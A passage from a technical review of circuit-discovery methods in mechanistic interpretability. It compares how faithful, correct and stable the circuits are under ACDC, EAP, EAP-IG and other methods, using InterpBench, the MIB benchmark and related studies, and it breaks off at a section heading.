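Suppose the program for calculating shares first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other item with a 0, then averages the marks up to each position. The base list a, x, b, x has the marks 0, 1, 0, 1. Replacing them with the marks from the source list x, x, a, b gives 1, 1, 0, 0, so the program outputs 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5. The network has to give the same output when the part assigned to marking receives its activations from the source run.

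This training does not stop other parts of the network from affecting the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that some heads and MLPs outside the intended circuit had large effects. They therefore added a strictness term, which replaces the activations of a part outside the circuit and penalises any change in the answer. The full training loss is

loss = behaviour loss + interchange loss + w × strictness loss

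where the behaviour loss measures errors in ordinary runs and w is between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained the 16 main Tracr-based networks until, on held-out inputs, replacing a part inside the circuit always had the effect the program predicted and replacing a part outside it never changed the answer.

The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network than Tracr's do. To test whether the networks also behave more like ordinary ones, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at various thresholds and patched the nodes it rejected. On 11 tasks, the networks' accuracy after patching correlated more strongly with that of ordinary trained networks than the accuracy of Tracr's networks did. But each network does only one task, so it has too few features to test how well a method works when many features share the same directions.

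Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main networks: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and subnetwork probing on nodes and on edges. ACDC recovered the circuits better than subnetwork probing on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

A later study gives figures for how well such circuits match the networks' answers. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four methods 30 times on each of ten InterpBench networks and cut every circuit to the size of the known one. For each network, they averaged the share of answers on which the circuits agreed with it:

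| Method | Lowest network average | Highest network average |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 99.7% | 100% |
| ACDC | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Learned edge masks | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| EAP | 25.8% | 99.7% |

EAP averaged above 95% on eight of the ten networks, so it was unreliable but not always poor. These figures measure how often a circuit's answers match the network's, not whether the method found the known circuit. A circuit can match the network's answers better than the correct circuit of the same size does. On one network, EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100% agreement, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit.

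### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues mainly wanted to test faithfulness scores themselves. They asked whether, when two circuits are the same size, the one with the better faithfulness score also matches the network's answers better on new prompts.

Geng and colleagues used the ten InterpBench networks and four tasks whose circuits had been found by hand: IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation and predicting the letters of an acronym. They made new circuits, without training any new networks, by removing random parts of a known circuit and adding the same number from outside it. They replaced a single part, or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit, usually making 30 random versions for each amount. They kept every version regardless of how well it worked, so no search method influenced which circuits they compared.

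InterpBench defines its known circuits by nodes, but Geng and colleagues compare circuits by edges, so they kept every outgoing edge of each node in the known circuit. In one network, this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. They checked that the converted circuits gave the same answers as the originals under all the patching methods in the study.

They gave each circuit two scores. The first, F, is a faithfulness score from 100 validation prompts. It is the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the circuit's, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The second, Q, comes from 100 different prompts:

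Q = average share of answers on which the circuit and the network agree

For Greater-Than, Q is instead how often the circuit outputs a later year. Geng and colleagues calculated Q by patching only with activations from other prompts, three per test prompt. For F, they also tried mean and zero patching.

Faithfulness misranks two circuits, B and W, if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

For example, suppose circuit B agrees with the network on 96% of answers and has a KL divergence of 0.30, while circuit W agrees on 93% and has a KL divergence of 0.25. W then scores as more faithful because its KL divergence is lower, even though it reproduces fewer of the network's answers.

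The hand-found circuits do not have to be correct for this comparison. Geng and colleagues use them as a starting point for the edits and to set a fixed size, and test them in the same way as the other circuits. The test therefore avoids much of the objection to hand-found standards, but it compares the circuits' behaviour instead of their mechanisms.

The table below shows how often faithfulness misranked two edited circuits, or two circuits from the same search method. The figures in brackets include only cases where the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher had a Q at least 5 percentage points lower. All percentages are calculated from Geng and colleagues' counts of pairs.

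| Circuits compared | F patched from other prompts | F patched with means | F patched with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, language models | 5.7% (0.7%) | 15.5% (5.9%) | 32.1% (21.0%) |
| Edited, InterpBench | 3.1% (0.7%) | 6.0% (2.2%) | 33.2% (23.2%) |
| Found by search, language models | 18.0% (0.7%) | 27.6% (2.6%) | 41.2% (9.5%) |
| Found by search, InterpBench | 8.7% (0.01%) | 12.0% (0.2%) | 28.9% (2.0%) |

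When F and Q use the same patching method, large errors are rare. Among circuits that search methods found in the language models, faithfulness misranked nearly one pair in five, but the median loss was only 0.67 points, which is two answers out of 300 on IOI. Some of these errors may be due to chance, because F and Q come from different small sets of prompts. The two scores also measure slightly different things, since a small change in probabilities can change the network's top answer while a larger one can leave it the same.

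Mean and zero patching produced many more large errors. On Greater-Than, zero patching misranked 53.4% of the edited pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But Q always uses activations from other prompts, so these columns also reflect how much a circuit's behaviour depends on the patching method. A version of Q based on zero patching might have agreed more often with the zero-patched scores.

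For the circuits found by search, the results by method were as follows, with F patched from other prompts:

| Method | Misranked, language models | Average loss (points) | Misranked, InterpBench | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Learned edge masks | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

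A method can have a high rate here and still find good circuits. EAP-IG had the highest rate on the language models, partly because many of its circuits were almost equally good. On Greater-Than, for instance, its circuits gave a later year 99.7% of the time on average. Its rate on InterpBench was low for a similar reason. Many of its circuits there matched the network on every answer, and Geng and colleagues do not count ties as errors.

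Changing the metric did little to reduce misranking. On the language models, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pairs and the probability difference 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence. In 8.5% of comparisons across the three patching methods, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher, so agreement between metrics is limited evidence that a circuit is better.

The InterpBench networks also test whether a circuit known to be correct scores higher on faithfulness than worse, edited circuits. When activations from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit, a worse circuit outscored the correct one in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons, and never by 5 points or more. When zeros replaced them, this happened 539 times, and in 364 of those cases the gap was at least 5 points. This may be because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks in a way that lets parts outside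 the circuit add a constant to the calculation. Activations from another prompt preserve this constant, but zeros remove it, which can make even the correct circuit fail.

Geng and colleagues propose a more general explanation, which they call context distortion. Patching the parts outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates these altered inputs rather than because it best reproduces the network's normal behaviour.

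To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the search results that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in Q by at least 0.5 points. They then restored the network's original activations on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the faithfulness ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically those leading into a single node, was enough in 60 cases.

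Since the circuits stayed the same, these reversals show that patched inputs can determine which circuit ranks higher. They are weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because a search with 50 attempts might also reverse many correct rankings. Restored activations can also give a circuit information it could not calculate by itself. Geng and colleagues therefore treat restoration as a diagnostic test, not a new faithfulness score.

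A circuit can have a better Q than another and still disagree with the network on most answers. On the Python documentation task, the hand-found circuit agreed with the network on only 34% of answers, and the circuits found by each search method agreed on 28% to 37% on average.

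## Benchmark results on language models

For most tasks, nobody knows the correct circuit in a language model trained on ordinary text, so benchmarks on these models mainly measure faithfulness. The circuit track of MIB, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on four tasks:

- IOI, with 40,000 sentences
- arithmetic, with about 75,000 questions that ask for the sum or difference of two numbers of up to two digits
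- multiple choice, with 260 questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt states the colour
- ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, with 5,000 in an easy part and 2,500 in a harder part called Challenge

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A circuit is not informative about a task the model cannot do, so MIB leaves out model-task pairs such as GPT-2 small on multiple choice, where accuracy is 6%. Eleven pairs remain.

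Each prompt comes with a fixed altered version, which supplies the activations for patching and partly defines what a circuit has to explain. For ARC, some altered prompts only reorder the answers or change their letters. Parts of the network that work out the science may then produce similar activations on both prompts, so a circuit could score well without them.

### Two scores for a whole range of sizes

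A method's faithfulness depends on how large its circuits are, so MIB tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, which allows comparisons between circuits made of nodes and circuits made of edges. If f(k) is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two summary scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

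with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well the circuits do the task, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from the network's own behaviour, and 0 is best. If f is 1.2 at every size, CPR is 1.2 and CMD is 0.2. If f is 0.8 at every size, CMD is again 0.2 but CPR falls to 0.8. Someone who wants to know how the network really behaves, mistakes included, should therefore look at CMD.

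Both scores give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges, the only ones a person could plausibly read, cover just 1% of the range of sizes. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 1% and a faithfulness of 1 from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.015, as good as most of the best scores in the table below.

IOI in GPT-2 small may be a real example of a faithfulness gap that barely changes CMD. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of up to 1,000 edges, or 3% of the network. EAP and EAP-IG circuits chosen by logit difference levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8. A gap of 0.2 over that range adds only 0.006 to CMD. In MIB, the CMD scores are 0.03 for EAP, 0.03 for EAP-IG and 0.02 for patching.

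### How the main methods score

The table gives results for three of the eleven pairs. They come from Mueller and colleagues and from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The final test always patches with activations from the altered prompts.

| Method | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI | CMD: Llama, ARC Challenge | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CPR: Llama, ARC Challenge |
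|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | – | – | – |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| EAP, with mean patching in the search | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
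| Nodes scored with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average by both measures. Circuits of whole nodes perform badly, probably because each node adds so many edges. In Llama, the best CMD is 0.18 on ARC Challenge and 0.01 on IOI.

More exact measurements did not always give better circuits. Patching each edge separately measures its true effect, but this method scored 0.49 for IOI in Qwen, worse than EAP-IG's 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few prompts because the method is slow. The method also tests each edge with all the others intact, so it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing many edges at once.

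A high CPR can mean that a circuit behaves unlike the network. For IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits have on average more than three times the network's logit difference. They contain parts that help with the task but leave out the parts that reduce the network's performance on it.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small network with a known IOI circuit and used AUC to measure how well each method recovered it. EAP-IG scored 0.81 with blended activations and 0.71 with blended inputs. Actually patching each edge scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random edges, although this method had the lowest (best) CMD in the table for IOI in GPT-2 small. The two results come from different networks, but they are a reason not to assume that a method with good faithfulness also recovers the true circuit well.

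### What greedy selection costs

The clearest measurement of what greedy selection costs comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who gave the same EAP-IG scores to a greedy algorithm and to an integer program. They also tested two changes to the scores and their use: bootstrapping, which drops edges whose sign is unstable across resampled prompts, and a reserved share of the circuit for positive edges. These are their CMD scores on MIB's validation data, where lower is better:

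| Model and task | Greedy | Integer program | Greedy with bootstrapping | Greedy with a positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0411 | 0.0370 | 0.0965 | 0.0221 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.0254 | 0.0242 | 0.2849 | 0.0217 |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.0564 | 0.0646 | 0.0350 | 0.0606 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.1403 | 0.1348 | 0.3260 | 0.1484 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 0.1234 | 0.1253 | 0.0906 | 0.1058 |
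| Gemma, ARC Easy | 0.0417 | 0.0477 | 0.0489 | 0.0548 |

The integer program did better than greedy selection on three of the six model-task pairs and worse on the other three. Its largest gain was 0.0055 and its largest loss was 0.0082, and on average it was very slightly worse. Measured by CPR, it did better on only two pairs. The clearest improvement was for Qwen on multiple choice, where CPR rose from 1.24 to 1.38.

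The other two changes had larger effects, both good and bad. Reserving a share for positive edges almost halved CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, but it made three pairs worse. Bootstrapping raised CPR on all six pairs, by 1% to 16%. It improved CMD on two pairs but made it much worse on others, including an elevenfold increase for IOI in Qwen.

The bootstrapping test is also less strict than it looks. Nikankin and colleagues resample the prompts τ times and keep an edge if the interval

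μ ± 1.96 × σ/√τ

lies clearly on one side of zero, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores. But the spread of bootstrapped scores already estimates the uncertainty in the score. Dividing it by √τ, with τ at 10, makes the interval about three times too narrow, and further resampling would narrow it more without any new prompts.

For the test data, Nikankin and colleagues combined the integer program with the positive share to lower CMD. CMD improved for four of the six pairs, by at most 0.0026, but worsened by 0.0102 for IOI in Gemma. They call the gains from integer programming modest. They saw most of the improvement in small circuits, which have little weight in CMD, so the comparison probably understates any benefit for those circuits.

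In these results, greedy selection does almost as well as the integer program when both use the same fixed, imperfect edge scores. This comparison does not measure how far the selected circuits are from the best ones, because the integer program also relies on those scores.

Nikankin and colleagues also entered their method in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition on MIB's private test data. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. According to Arad and colleagues, Nikankin's team had especially strong CMD scores, such as 0.01 for IOI in Qwen. But on multiple choice in Llama, the team's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG and 0.09 for plain EAP.

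Philipp Mondorf's team averaged the scores of several methods, including EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and learned edge masks. This gave a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, while CMD stayed at 0.03. Nicolò Brunello's team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. This gave a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric.

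### Fixed scores and repeated measurement

ACDC is greedy too, but it measures the network again after every deletion. Khadka compared it with EAP-IG and with the learned pruning policy, MechRL, on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small. The score was

f = 1 − D/D_cut

where D is the KL divergence between the network and the circuit, and D_cut is the divergence with every edge patched. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach an f of 0.9 on some of these behaviours:

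| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG with greedy selection | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Naming a capital | Not reached | Not reached with 3,000 | Not reached |

EAP-IG matched ACDC on Greater-Than and acronyms, but on IOI it needed almost five times as many edges. EAP-IG's circuit sizes are approximate because Khadka tested it only at certain sizes. Part of ACDC's advantage may come from how the circuits were scored, since ACDC chooses edges by KL divergence. However, when EAP-IG's edge scores were also based on KL divergence, it failed on different behaviours instead. For circuits small enough to read, poor edge scores therefore seem to do much more harm than selecting edges greedily from those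 scores.

The policy fell between the two on several behaviours. On nine of the ten behaviours, its circuits were at least as faithful as circuits of the same size built from the top-scoring EAP-IG edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept were not among those top-scoring edges. Deleting these edges lowered faithfulness on nine behaviours, though removing that large a share of almost any circuit might also lower it.

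Khadka also ran three checks on the circuits for seven behaviours that were not part of the policy's training:

- Necessity: after patching the circuit, the rest of the network had an f between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviour had collapsed.
- Specificity: random circuits of the same size had an f of 0.00 on all seven behaviours.
- Recovery: for the six behaviours where earlier work had named the important parts, the circuits contained 42 of the 44.

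These checks rule out circuits that are no better than chance, but they are easy to pass. In MIB, random edges have a CMD of about 0.75, as would be expected if random circuits recovered nothing even with half of the network's edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of equal size, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit with hundreds of useless edges would also pass the necessity check, as long as it included the important ones. Recovery does not count wrong parts, and a circuit of 400 to 1,200 edges can reach many of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

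### How the score depends on the patching method

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to patch all token positions or only some
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
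- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Patching nodes is a more lenient test of a circuit than patching edges. Suppose a circuit includes head A only because of its edge to a later component C. A test that patches whole nodes leaves A unpatched, so A's output reaches every later component, including through edges outside the circuit. Patching edges removes these extra connections. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by patching nodes, so they did not test those edges.

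Restoring a circuit in a corrupted run is a lenient test for a similar reason. The researcher copies in the activations of the circuit's parts from a normal run, where those parts received input from the whole network. The copied values can therefore contain information that the circuit could not have calculated alone.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the circuit's is 3.6 and 1.5, and the empty circuit's is 0 on both. The circuit recovers 90% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, for an average of 195%. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 5.1/4.5, or 113%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages first and patches with mean activations. MIB patches with activations from altered prompts, so the two sets of scores are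 not directly comparable.

Seth and colleagues found the same sensitivity in 2026 with newer methods. They ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and scored each circuit with two kinds of patching. The last column gives the share of 15 heads from the hand-found circuit that each method ranked among its top 15 parts.

| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted-input patching | Faithfulness, zero patching | Known heads found |
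|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.600 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.333 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.133 |

EAP-GP, which follows a curved path between the original and corrupted inputs, ties for first with one kind of patching and ranks second to last with the other. The same switch moves CD-T, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, from fourth to first. ACDC's low scores are probably weak evidence about ACDC itself, because Seth and colleagues converted its edges into a fixed number of nodes and attribute the low scores to that conversion.

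The effect of the patching method on the score varies between models. On IOI, the circuit EAP-IG found in Gemma-2 scored 1.000 with corrupted-input patching and 0.244 with zero patching. The corresponding scores for Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters, were 0.977 and 1.000.

Some findings hold when the method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a task in which the right answer is always one more than the ordinary sum. Patching a group of heads lowered accuracy to 0% and made the model give the ordinary sum every time. The result was the same whether the patch used zeros, means or values chosen for each prompt. This experiment tested whether the heads were necessary, not whether a circuit can do the task alone.

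Some tests of circuits are stricter than mean patching and harder to pass. Causal scrubbing, proposed by Chan and colleagues in 2022, has two main conditions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports early results in which one of these conditions by itself was much harder to satisfy than mean patching, even though the networks had been trained to have simple circuits. Another approach is to report several scores, as in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which tests the same sets of heads by removing them and by patching in two directions.

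### Why overlap and faithfulness can disagree

Seth and colleagues found that CD-T was faithful with both kinds of patching, but its top 15 parts included 12 MLPs and none of the known heads. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the faithfulness scores cover the whole circuit and some of the known heads may rank lower in it. Still, it shows that a method can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

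Hanna and colleagues studied the same problem by testing circuits on tasks other than the ones they were found for. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of nodes they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 50 nodes each and share 30, their overlap is 30/70, or 0.43.

Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86. Much of this correlation comes from circuits with almost no overlap, which rarely work on each other's tasks. At moderate overlap, the amount of overlap no longer predicted faithfulness. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") and the circuit for matching a capital to its country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of Greater-Than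 had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

One reason is that overlap is symmetrical, but one circuit can be faithful on another's task without the reverse being true. The category circuit was much larger, so it was more likely to contain what another task needed. Overlap also counts all parts equally, although losing one important edge can ruin a circuit. For example, a circuit can fail because it lacks the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, even if it shares nearly all of its other edges with a good circuit. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

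### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Since 2025, Anthropic has used a related method, attribution graphs, on its production models. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Then, for one prompt at a time, they graph how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output.

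The features only approximate the MLPs' outputs. An error node at each layer and token position holds the difference between the real output and the approximation. With these nodes included, the graph matches the model's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the behaviour. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot trace the source of the error. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show how the model computes those patterns.

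A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it by each node's estimated influence on the output. By default, they keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence, then enough edges to account for 98% of the remaining influence. They report that pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

In a harder test, which runs the imitation without error nodes, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer research model on about half of the prompts. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement of how often the method was useful and does not measure faithfulness. They say that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

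## Whether repeated runs find the same circuit

A circuit search can return different edges when a researcher changes the prompts or settings, much as repeated extractions produced different trees. Researchers usually measure agreement with the overlap score Hanna and colleagues used, but they count shared edges instead of shared nodes.

### Resampled prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. An edge's score varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers average it over a sample of prompts and keep the edges whose average passes a cut-off. Another sample would give slightly different averages, so edges near the cut-off could move in or out of the circuit.

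In GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean with real patching, and often larger than the mean with EAP. Averaging over more prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and 1% with 10,000. The variation therefore matters most for edges close to the cut-off.

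They then compared EAP-IG circuits after changing the prompts in three ways. The first was a bootstrap, which draws prompts from the original set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The second used newly generated prompts, and the third used paraphrases. The table gives the average overlap for the five model-task pairs tested in all three ways. Llama here has 1 billion parameters, and Llama-Instruct is a version trained to follow instructions.

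| Model and task | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits the least on average. Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but these figures from the 2026 conference version do not support that.

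The bootstrap results may overstate the instability. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new prompts, so the first two columns should be similar. But on IOI in Llama, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the network on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts. The two tests probably differed in something besides the resampling, such as the size or content of the original set of prompts.

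Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight model-task pairs they bootstrapped, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard.

Some of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient over the blended inputs. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step:

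score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

EAP-IG and CEAP differ when an activation changes unevenly as the corrupted prompt is blended into the original. Suppose an activation rises from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 3 on the original, and the task metric rises with it one for one until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching the activation would change the metric by 1. If the activation reaches 1 a tenth of the way through the blend, the gradient is 1 for that tenth and 0 afterwards. EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient, which gives 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while CEAP gives the correct score of 1.

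Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their patching effects, whereas EAP-IG may not. To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and handled each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. The theorem does not cover redundant parts, because their effects are not additive.

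### Method settings

A circuit can also change when the prompts stay the same. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG on Greater-Than in Llama-Instruct, varying the scoring, the averaging and the patching values. Six of the seven circuits each disagreed with the network on about 20% of prompts, making them about equally faithful by that measure, but their overlap with the most typical circuit of the seven was as low as 0.09.

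That figure comes from two circuits, one with 10 edges and one with 28, that share three edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one, their overlap would have been only 0.36. On IOI, the seven circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable faithful circuits would be.

Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small by varying the settings and the sampling together. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so every circuit left out the same 98.6% or so of the edges. The circuits were much less consistent in which edges they included. About half of the 464 edges appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and just four appeared in more than 80%.

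### Reworded prompts

A set of paraphrases can mix several sentence templates, and averaging over them may hide differences between the templates. Wu and colleagues therefore found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits. The two groups of subject-verb agreement templates described earlier had circuits with almost no edges in common. Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small.

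They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. This would also make it risky to control a model by editing a circuit. In one example, they took a circuit from one sentence and patched it into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether networks with mostly zero weights use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But on one of their two coding tasks, overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the networks may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

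A single circuit's faithfulness also varies from prompt to prompt. The variation remained when Wu and colleagues built a separate circuit for every prompt, so building circuits from averages across prompts does not fully explain it. The most extreme scores came from the small denominators described earlier. On those prompts, the absolute gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller than on others, so this kind of variation is mostly harmless.

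### Variants of one task

Low overlap does not show that two circuits work differently, so a better test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* does this for 32 variants of four tasks. The IOI variants include:

- three people: Mary, John and Sam go to the store, two of them give the third a drink, and the answer is the third person's name
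- letters for names: the two people are "Person X" and "Person Y", Person X gives the drink, and the answer is "Y"
- passive: "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given drink by", where the answer is "Mary"

For each variant, the researchers ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and tested the circuit on 200 other prompts. Let f(C, D) be the faithfulness of circuit C on test set D. The circuit for variant i fails to transfer to variant j if

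f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j) > noise floor

The noise floor estimates how far apart two faithfulness scores for the same circuit could be by chance. The researchers drew 2,000 pairs of resamples from each test set and set the floor at the score difference that 95% of the pairs stayed within. The median floor was 0.056, and each comparison used the higher of the two variants' floors.

The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

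| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, circuits did not transfer in both directions for any of the seven pairs of IOI variants. In four of the pairs, including the one that changes names to letters, neither circuit transferred. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A Qwen circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

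The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is more ambiguous, because one circuit may contain everything the other needs plus some extra parts. The test also assumes that each variant's own circuit works well. The GPT-2 circuit for three-person IOI scored −0.85 on its own variant, so almost any circuit could count as transferring to it.

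Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

A circuit can also be faithful because it combines several mechanisms. EAP-IG was run in Llama on an equal mix of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts, and the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Nearly all the mixed circuit's edges were also in one or both of the single-task circuits. Mixing prompts does not always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. Plain EAP's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding.

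One proposal is to group prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. In all seven cases where neither circuit transferred, this mostly separated the two variants. But the circuits from those groups clearly divided the prompts between them in only four cases, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

### Different edges, same computation

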